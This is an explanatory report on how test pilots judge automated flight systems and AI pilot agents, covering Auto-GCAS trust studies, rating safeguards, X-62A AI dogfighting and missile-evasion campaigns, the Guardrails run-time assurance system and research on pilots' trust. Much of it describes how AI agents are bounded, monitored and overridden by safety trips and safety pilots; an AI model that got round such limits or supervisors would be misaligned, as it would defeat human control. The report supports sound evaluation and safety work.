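Two reports on one group of test pilots describe in more detail how experts form opinions of an automated system. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which doesn't help a pilot who has passed out during a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so it can save them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

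Its designers followed three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. To find out when a recovery would become a nuisance, they had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Based on these flights, the designers set the system to act when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, a margin they call the "nuisance budget".

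*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) and *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) study the same 15 experimental test pilots. All of them had flown Auto-GCAS, and their median experience with it was two and a half years. The pilots answered an online survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes, which the researchers transcribed and searched for common themes. The researchers also watched test missions from briefing to debriefing and spent time with the pilots at conferences and meals.

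Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. They would accept a takeover only if it used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability and did not begin too early. In the interviews, pilots said that Auto-GCAS never acted sooner than they would have.

Lyons and colleagues identify three other influences. The pilots had seen that the system was reliable. They could also anticipate when it would take over, because two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other and meet at that moment. And the wings-level pull-up was familiar, since it matched how pilots train and fly.

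Koltai and colleagues report that pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS depended partly on factors unrelated to how it flew. Respect for the engineers raised pilots' trust before they had flown with the system. Pilots were also more willing to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it. Misinformation lowered trust. For example, one rumour claimed that Auto-GCAS had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft did not have it installed. Several pilots thought that their colleagues would benefit from the system but that they themselves were too good to need it.

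Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to plot their initial and final trust against the system's perceived capability. A diagonal line on the graph showed where trust matched capability. The 11 pilots who completed the graph tended to start well below the line and end slightly below it, which the researchers interpret as trust becoming calibrated while some healthy scepticism remained.

The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks, because the pilots compared their trust with their own opinion of the system's capability, not with its actual reliability. A pilot who greatly overestimated the system, and trusted it accordingly, would still be on the line. The pilots also had to remember their initial trust, and what people report about their trust can differ from how they act. Three of the 15 said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they fly, although its designers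 had assumed it wouldn't, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower with it.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots' involvement in the programme may have made the results too positive, and that interviews cannot establish causes. Good engineers tend to build better systems, so respect for the engineers isn't necessarily a bias. But test pilots had also helped set the 1.5-second threshold, so it is not surprising that it suited them.

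### Effective behaviour that looks wrong

If pilots trusted Auto-GCAS partly because it flew as they would, an expert may mark down a system that works just as well but flies differently. This matters for AI agents that don't copy human technique, such as those that have flown unfamiliar missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, a modified F-16. This bias is an inference from the interviews, and Lyons and colleagues did not test for it. All their pilots judged the same familiar pull-up, and they may have liked it mainly because it worked.

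A test would need two versions of the system that start their maneuvers at the same moment and clear the ground by the same distance. One might pull up over a ridge with its wings level, while the other banks hard and turns along the valley. If pilots who had seen the clearance distances still rated the turn lower, they would be judging something other than whether it avoided the ground.

Some of that difference could be justified. Taking back control is harder in a steep bank close to the ground than in a wings-level climb. An unfamiliar manoeuvre is also hard to tell from a malfunction, so the pilot may not know when to take over. The team could separate these concerns by asking whether the manoeuvre worked, whether the pilot could have taken over safely at any point, and whether the pilot would have done the same. The fact that the pilot would have flown it differently would be a poor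 reason, on its own, to lower the score.

### Harper and Cooper's safeguards

Harper and Cooper gave their advice for limiting these biases in their 1984 lecture, published in 1986. Most of the advice concerns what the team does before and between ratings.

Harper and Cooper want evaluation pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft, have experience with the task and are willing to report exactly what they find. These aims can conflict. Ordinary transport pilots caught the C-17's roll problem, but test pilots are usually better at describing a fault to an engineer. Harper and Cooper also recommend starting with one or a few pilots, then adding others once the engineers understand the comments, to check that understanding. Bailey and colleagues would not let any pilot who helped develop the test give formal ratings.

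In the briefing, pilots and engineers agree on the task and the performance standards. They also decide whether the pilots should rate only what they experience in a simulator or predict how the real aircraft would handle, since pilots who answer different questions will give different ratings. The practice flights with good and bad examples are mainly for pilots who know only one or two aircraft. Bailey and colleagues add that the same engineers should brief every pilot, and that the experiment should mix good and bad versions throughout so that pilots keep a sense of the whole scale.

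During the ratings, the team does not tell pilots which version of the aircraft they are flying or what results other pilots got. Pilots may discuss the tasks with one another but not their ratings, and they stay out of other pilots' debriefings until they have finished their own evaluations. Otherwise one confident pilot could persuade the rest. Some pilots are uneasy with this because they are used to knowing at once how well they have done. Harper and Cooper advise engineers to reassure them from time to time that their evaluations are useful.

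The team also repeats some versions under new identifying numbers, so the pilot does not know they are repeats. Harper and Cooper suggest adding a third to a half more evaluations for these repeats, so an experiment with 12 versions would have 16 to 18 evaluations. They expect a pilot's ratings of the same version to vary by less than one point.

Suppose a pilot gives version 7 a rating of 3, on a scale where lower is better, just after flying two terrible versions. Later, just after two excellent ones, she flies the same version relabelled as version 15 and gives it a 5. The change suggests that she is comparing each version with the ones she has just flown. If her ratings improved on every repeat, whatever came before, she would more likely be adapting to the faults. But repeats can't reveal a constant bias, since a pilot who favours a design will probably favour it both times.

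Harper and Cooper want pilots to answer the scale's yes-or-no questions aloud, then explain why each of the two neighbouring ratings would be wrong. A listening engineer can hear a pilot hesitate at a boundary or give reasons that don't support the number. Comments are also the best chance of catching a fault hidden by the pilot's skill. For example, a pilot may mention having to start every correction early, though comments won't reveal this if the pilot has stopped noticing it.

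Bailey and colleagues endorsed most of this advice in 2009, but they too relied on experience. Concealment and repeated measurements are standard in other experimental sciences, so the case for them does not depend on flight testing alone. Neither group reports running the same evaluation with and without the safeguards to see how much the ratings change.

### Whether training makes raters more accurate

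Training raters has some experimental support. In *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, Xie studied 29 certified flight instructors at Purdue University. They watched scripted videos of student pilots in a training device for a small business jet and graded the students. The treatment group attended a workshop. A control group did not, which helps separate the workshop's effect from any improvement in consistency that came just from practice.

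The workshop had three parts. In behaviour-observation training, raters generally learn to notice and record what someone does before judging it. Performance-dimension training covers the separate qualities on the grading form, and frame-of-reference training uses examples to show what performance deserves each grade. After the workshop, raters in the treatment group agreed significantly more with one another and with the referent.

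Embry-Riddle's *Gold Standards Training and Evaluator Calibration of Pilot School Check Instructors* reports less encouraging results from similar training. Ten check instructors, who test students at pilot schools, graded performances before and after the training. The researchers expected every measure of agreement and accuracy to improve, but the results were mixed. With ten people and no control group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, so Xie's experiment is better evidence.

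Unlike test pilots, the Purdue instructors watched other people fly, so they had no compensation of their own to notice, and they judged students instead of aircraft. Agreement with the referent also shows accuracy only if the referent is accurate. If the people who set the reference grades had undervalued an effective but unusual technique, frame-of-reference training would teach everyone to undervalue it, and both measures of agreement would still rise.

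A test team could partly avoid this problem by training pilots on planted faults. Engineers might add a 0.15-second delay to a simulator's response in some runs, without telling the pilots which. The team could then count how often each pilot reported the delay. This would identify pilots who were compensating for a fault without noticing it, though it would not reveal the correct Cooper-Harper rating.

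## Flight campaigns with AI pilots on the X-62A

Since late 2022, the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base has tested AI agents as pilots, mainly on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Its staff and students planned test points, moved from easier to harder conditions, and debriefed the agents' developers after flights. These campaigns are the closest thing so far to a trial of flight-test methods on AI agents, although their purpose was not to compare those methods with others.

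### From a simulator contest to live flight

DARPA began the ACE programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in air combat. It chose dogfighting, close combat between aircraft within sight of each other, as the test problem. The first stage was the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in a simulator that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, trained agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-against-one fights. APL gave them practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level, and the best had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

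In the final in August 2020, the agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and one another on the second. On the third day, the top four competed in a knockout round, and the winner faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger". The winning agent, from Heron Systems, beat him 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

DeMay and colleagues conclude that AI agents could surpass human experts. The agent won all five fights, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it and the pilot were equally good, so it was probably better than this pilot in this simulator. But he was only one pilot, and he wore a virtual-reality headset, which cannot reproduce the forces of a hard turn. Defense News reports that the agents' developers had not yet trained them to follow safety rules, including the ones that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, so the agents also had more freedom than a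 real pilot would. The score is therefore evidence of skill at winning simulated fights, but it is weak evidence of the ability to fly safely.

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small uncrewed aircraft next, but went straight to the X-62A. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron estimates that this saved a year or more. Agents from four developers flew the jet against virtual opponents in December 2022. Hefron reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he does not describe.

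### How an agent flies the X-62A

The Air Force built the X-62A in the 1990s to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Engineers can program it to respond like a business jet or a transport, for example, while a pilot flies it. They later adapted this system to accept commands from an AI agent. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) describes a typical test:

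1. The safety pilot, an F-16 instructor with special training on the X-62A, sits in the back seat and flies to the planned altitude and speed.
2. The person in the front seat loads a model of the aircraft that the X-62A will imitate, and the pilot switches it on.
3. The person in front uses a tablet to load an agent.
4. The crew selects one of the planned patterns and pushes a button to give the agent control.
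5. The agent flies the pattern and responds to simulated aircraft. The safety pilot can shut it off at any moment, which returns the jet to its normal F-16 controls.

In the second step, the X-62A may imitate a standard F-16, even though it is an F-16 itself. This keeps the quirks of one jet from affecting the results.

APL wrote the software that connects each developer's agent to the aircraft, so the crew can replace one agent with another without rebuilding anything. Engineers switched agents in minutes during the December 2022 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, says that crews could even switch versions of an agent in the air between fights. This setup suits comparisons between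 agents, since two of them can fly the same test point on the same day in the same jet.

Engineers proved the safety trips in the late 1990s, before the agents existed, and the trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, the trip disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and an ACE safety pilot, found the experience disconcerting because things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. Because the school left the trips unchanged when it installed the AI, Gray could classify all these flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, even though he called the agents "completely unproven robots".

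Gray's classification depends on bounding what the agent can do, as Javorsek recommends, and is no measure of how well any agent flies.

The agents also had to obey training rules, which all fighter pilots follow in practice combat so that nobody gets hurt. Shield AI, the agent developer that had bought Heron Systems, gives two examples in *Autonomy for the World*. An agent had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, or the crew would stop the fight. Johns Hopkins APL built the training rules into the software that connects the agents to the jet, and its team monitored them there.

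A rule like this is pass or fail. Instruments can measure whether the aircraft came within 1,000 feet, so raters do not have to agree on a judgment. The disadvantage is that an agent that stays 1,010 feet away gets the same result as one that stays 5,000 feet away. The first agent would pass even if it had been heading for a collision until the other pilot turned away.

### The 21 flights

The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time and reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

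Over about two weeks in September 2023, the agents fought a human pilot in a real F-16. They flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the jets were just over a second from a collision at the closest point. A safety pilot would have had almost no time to notice and correct a mistake, so the team had to rely on what it had established in the earlier, slower stages.

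Kohler says the safety pilots never had to switch off an agent during the dogfights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in a DARPA video who says there were "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign.

These are good results, but they are weak evidence about how often an agent would break a rule. If every flight had the same independent chance of a violation, 21 clean flights would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 13%, because 0.87²¹ is roughly 0.05. Even that calculation is generous, because the agents kept changing. No single version flew all 21 flights, and an early clean flight may be weak evidence about the software that flew in September. The result is better evidence for the whole process of training, checking and limiting the agents than for any one agent.

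The absence of takeovers is harder to interpret. It could mean that the agents flew well, or that the safety pilots trusted the automatic trips to act for them. A trip is not the same as a pilot pressing the switch, so an agent that repeatedly ran into the limits and one that never came near them could both finish a campaign without a takeover, though the first would have a much worse record. The Air Force's announcement gives no count of trips, and the number of dogfights is missing too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 flights before the dogfights began, whereas Kohler and Defense News count the September flights among the 21.

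Officials also refused to say who won. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that they cited national security, and that Valpiani said only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron argued that asking who won misses the purpose of the tests, which was to show that a team could test such agents safely. That description is fair, but Valpiani told Defense One that trust in ACE meant achieving the objectives of the fight while complying with the rules. The public has only the team's word that the agents complied with the rules, and it can't check whether they achieved the objectives.

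Partial claims about who won have since become public. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, Copp (2024) reported for the Associated Press in May 2024 that the X-62A had flown about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight, and that some agents were already beating human pilots. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that its AI fighter pilot wins 99.9% of its engagements, but he did not say who the opponents were or whether the fights were in the air. Neither claim comes with a table of results that an outsider could examine.

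The flight Copp described carried Frank Kendall, then the Secretary of the Air Force. For about an hour, the agent manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 at up to five times the force of gravity. Kendall and the safety pilot never touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. Kendall said publicly after this one flight that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight's test points were parts of a dogfight, so they could not show how an agent would choose a target.

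The flight also shows that press reports are weak evidence of compliance. Copp writes that the jets raced "within 1,000 feet of each other", whereas Shield AI gives 1,000 feet as the minimum separation. If both figures are exact and the same limit applied that day, either the agent or the other pilot broke the rule. More probably, one of the figures is rounded. The flight recordings would show whether the jets came closer than the limit allowed.

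### A remark that became a constraint

Shield AI describes one case in which pilots' judgment changed an agent. On early test flights, pilots noticed that the agent was too aggressive when it closed in to fire its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed based on the distance to the target. Engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety on later flights.

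Shield AI doesn't publish the rule, but a simple version shows how it could work. Suppose the agent may close at no more than one twentieth of the distance per second:

v ≤ r / 20

where r is the distance in feet and v the closing speed in feet per second. At 3,000 feet, the agent may close at 150 feet per second, and at 1,500 feet it has to slow to 75. It is then always at least 20 seconds from a collision at its current closing speed. An agent that closes at a constant 300 feet per second would be only five seconds away at 1,500 feet, and it would have much less time to aim.

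The remark was useful because it identified a fault and suggested a remedy, as Harper and Cooper want pilots' comments to do. Training an agent only to win does not discourage fast approaches if they score hits in the simulator. Shield AI's standards for live flight were that an agent should win more than 90% of the fights it began as the attacker and lose fewer than 10% of those it began as the defender. An agent could meet both standards and still make approaches that pilots considered too fast.

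However, the only source is the company that built and sells the agent, and it gives no measurements from before or after the change. Shield AI also measured how smoothly its agents used the controls and how accurately they aimed, which might have revealed the problem without a pilot. The agents were changing almost daily, so some other change may have contributed to the improvement. Testers could have checked this on the X-62A by loading agents with and without the constraint and flying the same approaches with each, without telling the pilots which was which.

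In the debriefings, Shield AI's engineers and the test pilots discussed whether the agent had made the right decisions at the right time, how well it had responded to an unpredictable opponent, and whether pilots could anticipate and understand what it did. These would make reasonable criteria for a rating form, but the company describes the discussions as a source of insight and does not report any scores.

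### A human pilot against the limits

A safety trip protects the aircraft but ends the test point. In September 2024, the Test Pilot School flew a system called Guardrails, which corrects dangerous commands gradually and lets the flight continue. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew the X-62A and deliberately tried to break the limits.

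Guardrails is a form of run time assurance, like the program in the Have Leash plan. But instead of substituting the closest safe command, it mixes the pilot's command with the command for a prepared escape manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_escape

The weight λ depends on h, the smallest margin the jet would have left if it began its escape now:

λ = exp(−βh)

where β sets how quickly Guardrails takes over as the margin shrinks. When h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and Guardrails has full control.

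Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude and β is 0.01 per foot. With a margin of 300 feet, λ is about 0.05, so the pilot will hardly feel the correction. With a margin of 100 feet, λ is about 0.37. If the pilot is pushing the nose down at 0.2 g and the escape manoeuvre needs 1.5 g, the jet receives a command for about 0.7 g. The jet is still descending, but Guardrails' share of the command grows as the margin shrinks.

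In one of the real tests, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between the two throughout, and the pilot always kept some control. In another, the pilot flew at a geofence, and Guardrails turned the jet to fly alongside it. The pilot rolled hard towards the boundary for about 25 seconds but could not cross it. The final tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a load limit, and in one of them the pilot repeatedly tried to breach the limits for ten minutes.

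Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, although the jet exceeded its 4 g load limit by fractions of a g. The guardrails limited the command correctly, but the aircraft overshot it because its controls respond in a more complicated way than in the simple model. The excess was harmless here, but engineers would need to leave a margin if they were setting the limit to keep the wing from failing.

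The jet also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit. Each time Guardrails pushed back, the margin grew and the pilot regained control, then pushed again and used up the margin. This resembles a pilot-induced oscillation. A rating on the six-level scale for such oscillations would have shown whether the bouncing was a nuisance or a reason to change the design, but Singletary and colleagues do not report one. They could reduce the motion by giving Guardrails more authority near the limits, but they chose to leave that authority with the pilot.

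Having a human try to make a protection fail is a sensible way to test it before trusting it with an agent, and it gives stronger evidence than the clean ACE flights. It still may not cover what a faulty agent would do. For example, a neural network could reverse its commands many times a second, which a human hand cannot do. The tests also did not include a second aircraft, so they don't show whether Guardrails could prevent a collision in a dogfight.

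### Have Remy and unfamiliar manoeuvres

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project in which agents learned to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them on simplified scenarios with randomly varied conditions. The developers hope that an agent that has coped with many slightly different versions of an aircraft will also cope with the real one.

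The best agents went through three increasingly realistic levels of simulation. At the last level, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five agents then flew the X-62A on about six live flights. A run ended when the agent evaded the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits.

This is the build-up in realism that the Department of Defense's guidebook describes. The simulations also gave the crew a prediction for each agent, which ACE's public accounts barely mention. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes software that monitored how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation. The company reports more than 100 test points and calls the transfer from simulation to flight robust, but does not publish the size of the differences.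 According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agents pulled just under 6 g, and no pilot had to intervene.

The agents mostly flew manoeuvres the crews expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes did things he would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. James Wang, a flight test engineer who was on board for one such manoeuvre, recalled that, to turn left, the agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats.

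The manoeuvre is physically sound. A pilot normally turns left by banking left and pulling, so the wings' lift points left. If the aircraft banks right and the pilot pushes instead, the lift reverses and again points left. Pilots rarely turn this way because the human body tolerates negative g much less well than positive g. This limit doesn't affect how an agent flies unless its developers account for it in training.

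Aerospace America does not give enough detail to tell whether the turn was a clever evasion or a defect. The agent may have beaten the missile because of it, or an ordinary left turn may have worked just as well and been easier on the crew. The answer might also differ between an uncrewed aircraft and a jet with two people in it. The safety trips allowed the crew to let the agent finish the turn and find out what it was doing.

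The participants wanted to know whether agents trained in this way could transfer from simulation to flight, and all agreed that they could. They stressed that the number of missiles evaded was not the point, because some were impossible to evade. But without a published standard for a successful transfer, an outsider can't tell how large a mismatch between simulation and flight would have changed their minds. OJ Sanchez, then the head of the Lockheed Martin division that built the agents, told Defense One (2026) that the aircraft had responded "in a tactically appropriate way". This is the developer's own assessment, and it leaves unclear which other responses would have been inappropriate.

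### Counts and remarks, but no ratings

In the latest X-62A campaign, HAVE HEAT, an agent used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 jet. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates the tests to April 2026. In ACE, the agents did not have to detect their opponent because the test system sent them the opponent's data directly (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights but not how many the agent attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

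The accounts of ACE, Have Remy and HAVE HEAT contain no structured pilot ratings of the agents. They give the numbers of flights, test points and interventions, along with pilots' remarks. The Test Pilot School may have unreleased ratings, and ACE separately studied how much pilots trusted an agent. The familiar rating scales would have been awkward to use because they measure how hard the pilot worked, and the safety pilots were mostly watching.

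If three safety pilots had separately rated the aggressive approaches before and after the change, readers would know whether the pilots agreed that there was a problem and how much of it remained. A debriefing remark can come from one pilot or from all of them. It also tends to enter the record only when something stands out, which is why Cooper and Harper wanted pilots to answer the same questions every time.

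One dogfight without an accident is still enough to prove that an AI agent can fly one against a crewed fighter, and one remark that leads to a repair shows that a pilot can help developers find a fault. But case reports like these are poor evidence of how often either will happen. Nearly all the information comes from DARPA, the Air Force and the developers, who had reasons to publicise success. The ACE team was a finalist for a major aviation award, and the companies hope to sell their agents. An agent that failed its simulator tests, or flew so badly that the team dropped it, would be unlikely to appear in a press release.

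The X-62A campaigns cannot show that test pilots' judgment made the agents better than automated testing would have. Each campaign used pilots, instruments and simulations together, so we cannot tell from its success what any one of them contributed. To test the value of the pilots' judgment, one group of engineers would have to improve an agent using only the recorded data, while another group improved an agent using the same data and the pilots' comments. Test pilots who had not worked with either group could then fly against both agents.

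### A wrong turn on a simple task

Greg Search, the test pilot who wrote the 2025 paper, later became the first Air Force pilot to operate one of its new Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes his testing of the YFQ-42A in the autumn of 2025. On the software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent only had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and stay within an area on the map. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, so he overrode it and sent the aircraft on a planned heading.

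In ACE, agents flew two weeks of dogfights without a takeover, while this agent, on a different aircraft and with different software, needed help to stay in a box. Search's explanation is that a task's difficulty for a human is a poor guide to its difficulty for an agent. An agent trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area, he suggests, might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission over an area with another shape. Build-up from "easy" tasks to "hard" ones may therefore put the test points in the wrong order. He gives no test results to support this, but it is a good reason not to treat a successful dogfight as proof that an agent can handle routine flying.

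Search's instinct as a test pilot was to stop whenever the machine surprised him. He now thinks this habit would waste an agent's main advantage, which is finding solutions its operator did not anticipate. He wants the Air Force to write a manual that teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". They would use probabilities from simulations, which would show how reliable the agent is at each task, instead of gut feeling. The manual would also account for how much attention the operator can spare, since a fighter pilot may be able to send a command only once every five minutes during an intercept.

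His own intervention shows how hard this is. He overrode the agent partly to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, which could have caused a collision. That was reasonable on a first flight, when a missed malfunction could destroy an aircraft and an unnecessary override would lose only a test point. In combat, an override might stop the agent from doing something useful. An operator therefore can't use the same threshold in both situations, and Search does not say what either threshold should be.

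He also does not explain how an operator could tell, in the few seconds available, whether a surprising action is smart or a fault. Software like Have Remy's monitor could help by showing whether the agent had behaved the same way in simulation under similar conditions. If it had, and the result was good, the operator would have some reason to let it continue. If it had never done anything similar, a fault would be more likely. But an agent that has learned to make a wrong turn will make it in the simulator too, so the operator also needs to know where the aircraft must not go.

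## Experiments on pilots' trust in autonomy

Search overrode the YFQ-42A's agent partly because he feared another unexpected turn. A more trusting operator might have waited. How often people override an agent therefore depends on their trust as well as on how the agent flies. In the ACE programme, DARPA had researchers study pilots' trust separately from the agents' performance.

### Why ACE treated trust as a separate problem

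DARPA's *ACE*, the official programme description, lists improving agents' performance and calibrating pilots' trust as separate challenges. DARPA wanted one pilot to direct several aircraft, choosing targets and weapons while agents handled the manoeuvring. A pilot who constantly watches an agent has no attention left for that job, however well the agent flies.

A pilot can't tell from an agent's score when to rely on it, either. The agent that beat an experienced pilot 5–0 in simulation had "perfect state information", which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. A pilot who had seen only the score might expect too much of the same agent once it had to work from real sensors.

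DARPA (2020) gave the two problems to different contractors. Five organisations developed agents, while SoarTech developed methods for measuring pilots' trust and designed new cockpit displays. The agents' developers therefore did not have to measure trust in their own products. But SoarTech was trying to influence trust as well as measure it, and the head of the DARPA office running ACE said that it was ultimately about "a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy". That goal can make it easy for researchers to treat any rise in trust as a success.

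Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, planned to build trust through increasingly realistic experiments, according to his slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021). SoarTech brought in the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which has two-seat L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that record a pilot's physiological responses. DARPA reported that Air Force test pilots had made many flights in these jets by February 2023. The Test Pilot School also hosted a trust experiment in simulators that January, and DARPA planned trust flights on the X-62A for later in the year.

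### When trust is too low or too high

In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), Taylor, who worked on ACE at SoarTech, uses a definition by the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It compares the agent's actual chance of success at a task (p_auto), the pilot's own chance (p_man), and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance (p_trust):

overtrust: p_trust > p_man > p_auto

undertrust: p_trust < p_man < p_auto

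Suppose a pilot would succeed at a task 70% of the time. These invented cases show what her trust would lead her to do:

| Agent's actual success rate | Pilot's estimate of it | What the pilot does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Flies by hand | Undertrust, which costs 20 points of success |
| 50% | 80% | Leaves the agent on | Overtrust, which also costs 20 points |
| 90% | 75% | Leaves the agent on | The right choice, despite a low estimate |

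In the last case, her trust doesn't match the agent's reliability, so it is not strictly calibrated, but the error does no harm. The definition considers only one task, but a pilot might sensibly use an agent that fights slightly worse than she does if this frees her to direct three other aircraft.

Both errors also distort an evaluation. Suppose an agent would fly too close to its opponent on 5 of 100 approaches. A wary safety pilot takes over 25 times, including those five, while a complacent one, busy with the radio, takes over on only one of the five, so the same agent's intervention count depends on the pilot. The wary pilot also cuts short 20 approaches that would have gone well, and the testers never see how the agent would have finished them. They see more of the agent's flying with the complacent pilot, but four approaches go past the limit and one might end in a collision.

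Overtrust can also leave a supervised system effectively unsupervised. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* describes friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air defence system, which had a human in the loop. The article attributes them to excess trust, which made Patriot a fully autonomous weapon in practice. An evaluator who tests an agent with an overly trusting supervisor may credit the team with a safeguard it doesn't have.

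### Measuring trust during a dogfight

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried to measure pilots' trust during a dogfight. Nine evaluation pilots took part in an experiment with nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent flew the pilot's aircraft against an adversary while the pilot monitored the agent and worked on a second task as mission manager.

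When a pilot has a second task, the way she divides her attention is better evidence of whether she trusts the agent, because each look at the agent takes time away from her other work. A pilot with nothing else to do can watch the agent constantly whether or not she trusts it.

Highland and colleagues identified three possible indicators of trust: whether pilots disengaged the agent, how much they visually cross-checked it, and their mental workload. They checked these indicators against conventional trust questionnaires. The indicators can show changes that a questionnaire alone might miss, because trust can change several times in a fight and a pilot may not remember each change afterwards.

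Each indicator can also change for reasons other than trust. A pilot who disengages an agent just before a collision may trust it as much as it deserves. A pilot may check the agent's display often because it is hard to read. Workload is especially ambiguous. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, set out to identify what drives workload while an agent flies, including the information on the displays and the distance between the aircraft. If a pilot's workload jumps whenever the opponent gets close, the measurement partly reflects the opponent's distance and not only the pilot's trust in the agent.

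Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet determined whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low, which is their study's most important limit. To find out, they would have to compare that trust with what the agent was about to do.

To make this comparison, testers could calculate the share of the agent's failures that each pilot prevented and the share of its successful runs that each pilot interrupted. In the invented example, the wary pilot prevented all five failures but interrupted 20 of the 95 good approaches, or 21%. The complacent pilot prevented one of the five failures and interrupted no good approaches. A pilot with well-calibrated trust might prevent all five failures and interrupt one good approach.

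To calculate these rates, the testers need to know what the agent would have done after each takeover. They could continue the run in a simulator from that moment, although the result would be only as accurate as the simulator. A good agent rarely fails, so the testers would probably have to plant faults to see whether pilots catch them.

### Displays that change trust

Researchers in ACE also tried to correct pilots' trust during a fight. Taylor describes displays that SoarTech built for a virtual-reality headset. One showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another gave an estimate, such as a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, based on a separate assessment of the agent's past performance in similar situations. A third warned of the direction and force of the next turn.

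Pilots found the offensive-or-defensive indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate, and Taylor notes that it is useful only if it is reliable. The turn warning was not fully working when the pilots evaluated it. The designers had to slow the displays down because the agents reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person could follow.

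These early findings do not include measurements of whether the displays improved trust calibration. Taylor does cite an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which all four types of cue tested improved calibration compared with no cue. He also points out that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the agent less.

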